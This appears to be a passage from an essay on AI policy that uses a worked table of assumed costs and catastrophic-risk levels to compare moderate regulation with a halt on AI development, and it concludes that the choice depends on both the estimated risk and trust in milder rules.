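A rough comparison shows how danger and difficulty interact. It measures the loss each policy imposes by the catastrophic risk, in percentage points, that people would accept to avoid it. Suppose that loss is 0.02 points for moderate rules and 5 points for a halt. The 5 points are close to one of Jones's estimates of the risk that AI's benefits could justify. Suppose also that a halt removes 90% of the danger, while moderate rules remove either 90%, as Maria would expect, or 5%, as Tom would.

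| Risk without either | Moderate rules remove | Net gain from moderate rules | Net gain from a halt | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.88 points | −4.1 points | Moderate rules |
| 1% | 5% | 0.03 points | −4.1 points | Moderate rules, barely |
| 25% | 90% | 22.48 points | 17.5 points | Moderate rules |
| 25% | 5% | 1.23 points | 17.5 points | A halt |

With these numbers, Blake's claim holds for anyone who thinks moderate rules work well. It fails for someone who doubts that they do, because that person should choose moderate rules if they put the danger at 1% and a halt if they put it at 25%. A high estimate of the danger does not by itself justify a halt, since someone at 25% who trusts moderate rules should still prefer them.

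The costs are guesses, and a shorter or narrower halt would cost less than 5 points. A legislator who accepts roughly these figures can vote for mandatory testing without deciding whether the risk is 1% or 25%, but before voting on a halt would need to judge how large the risk is and whether anything milder would work.
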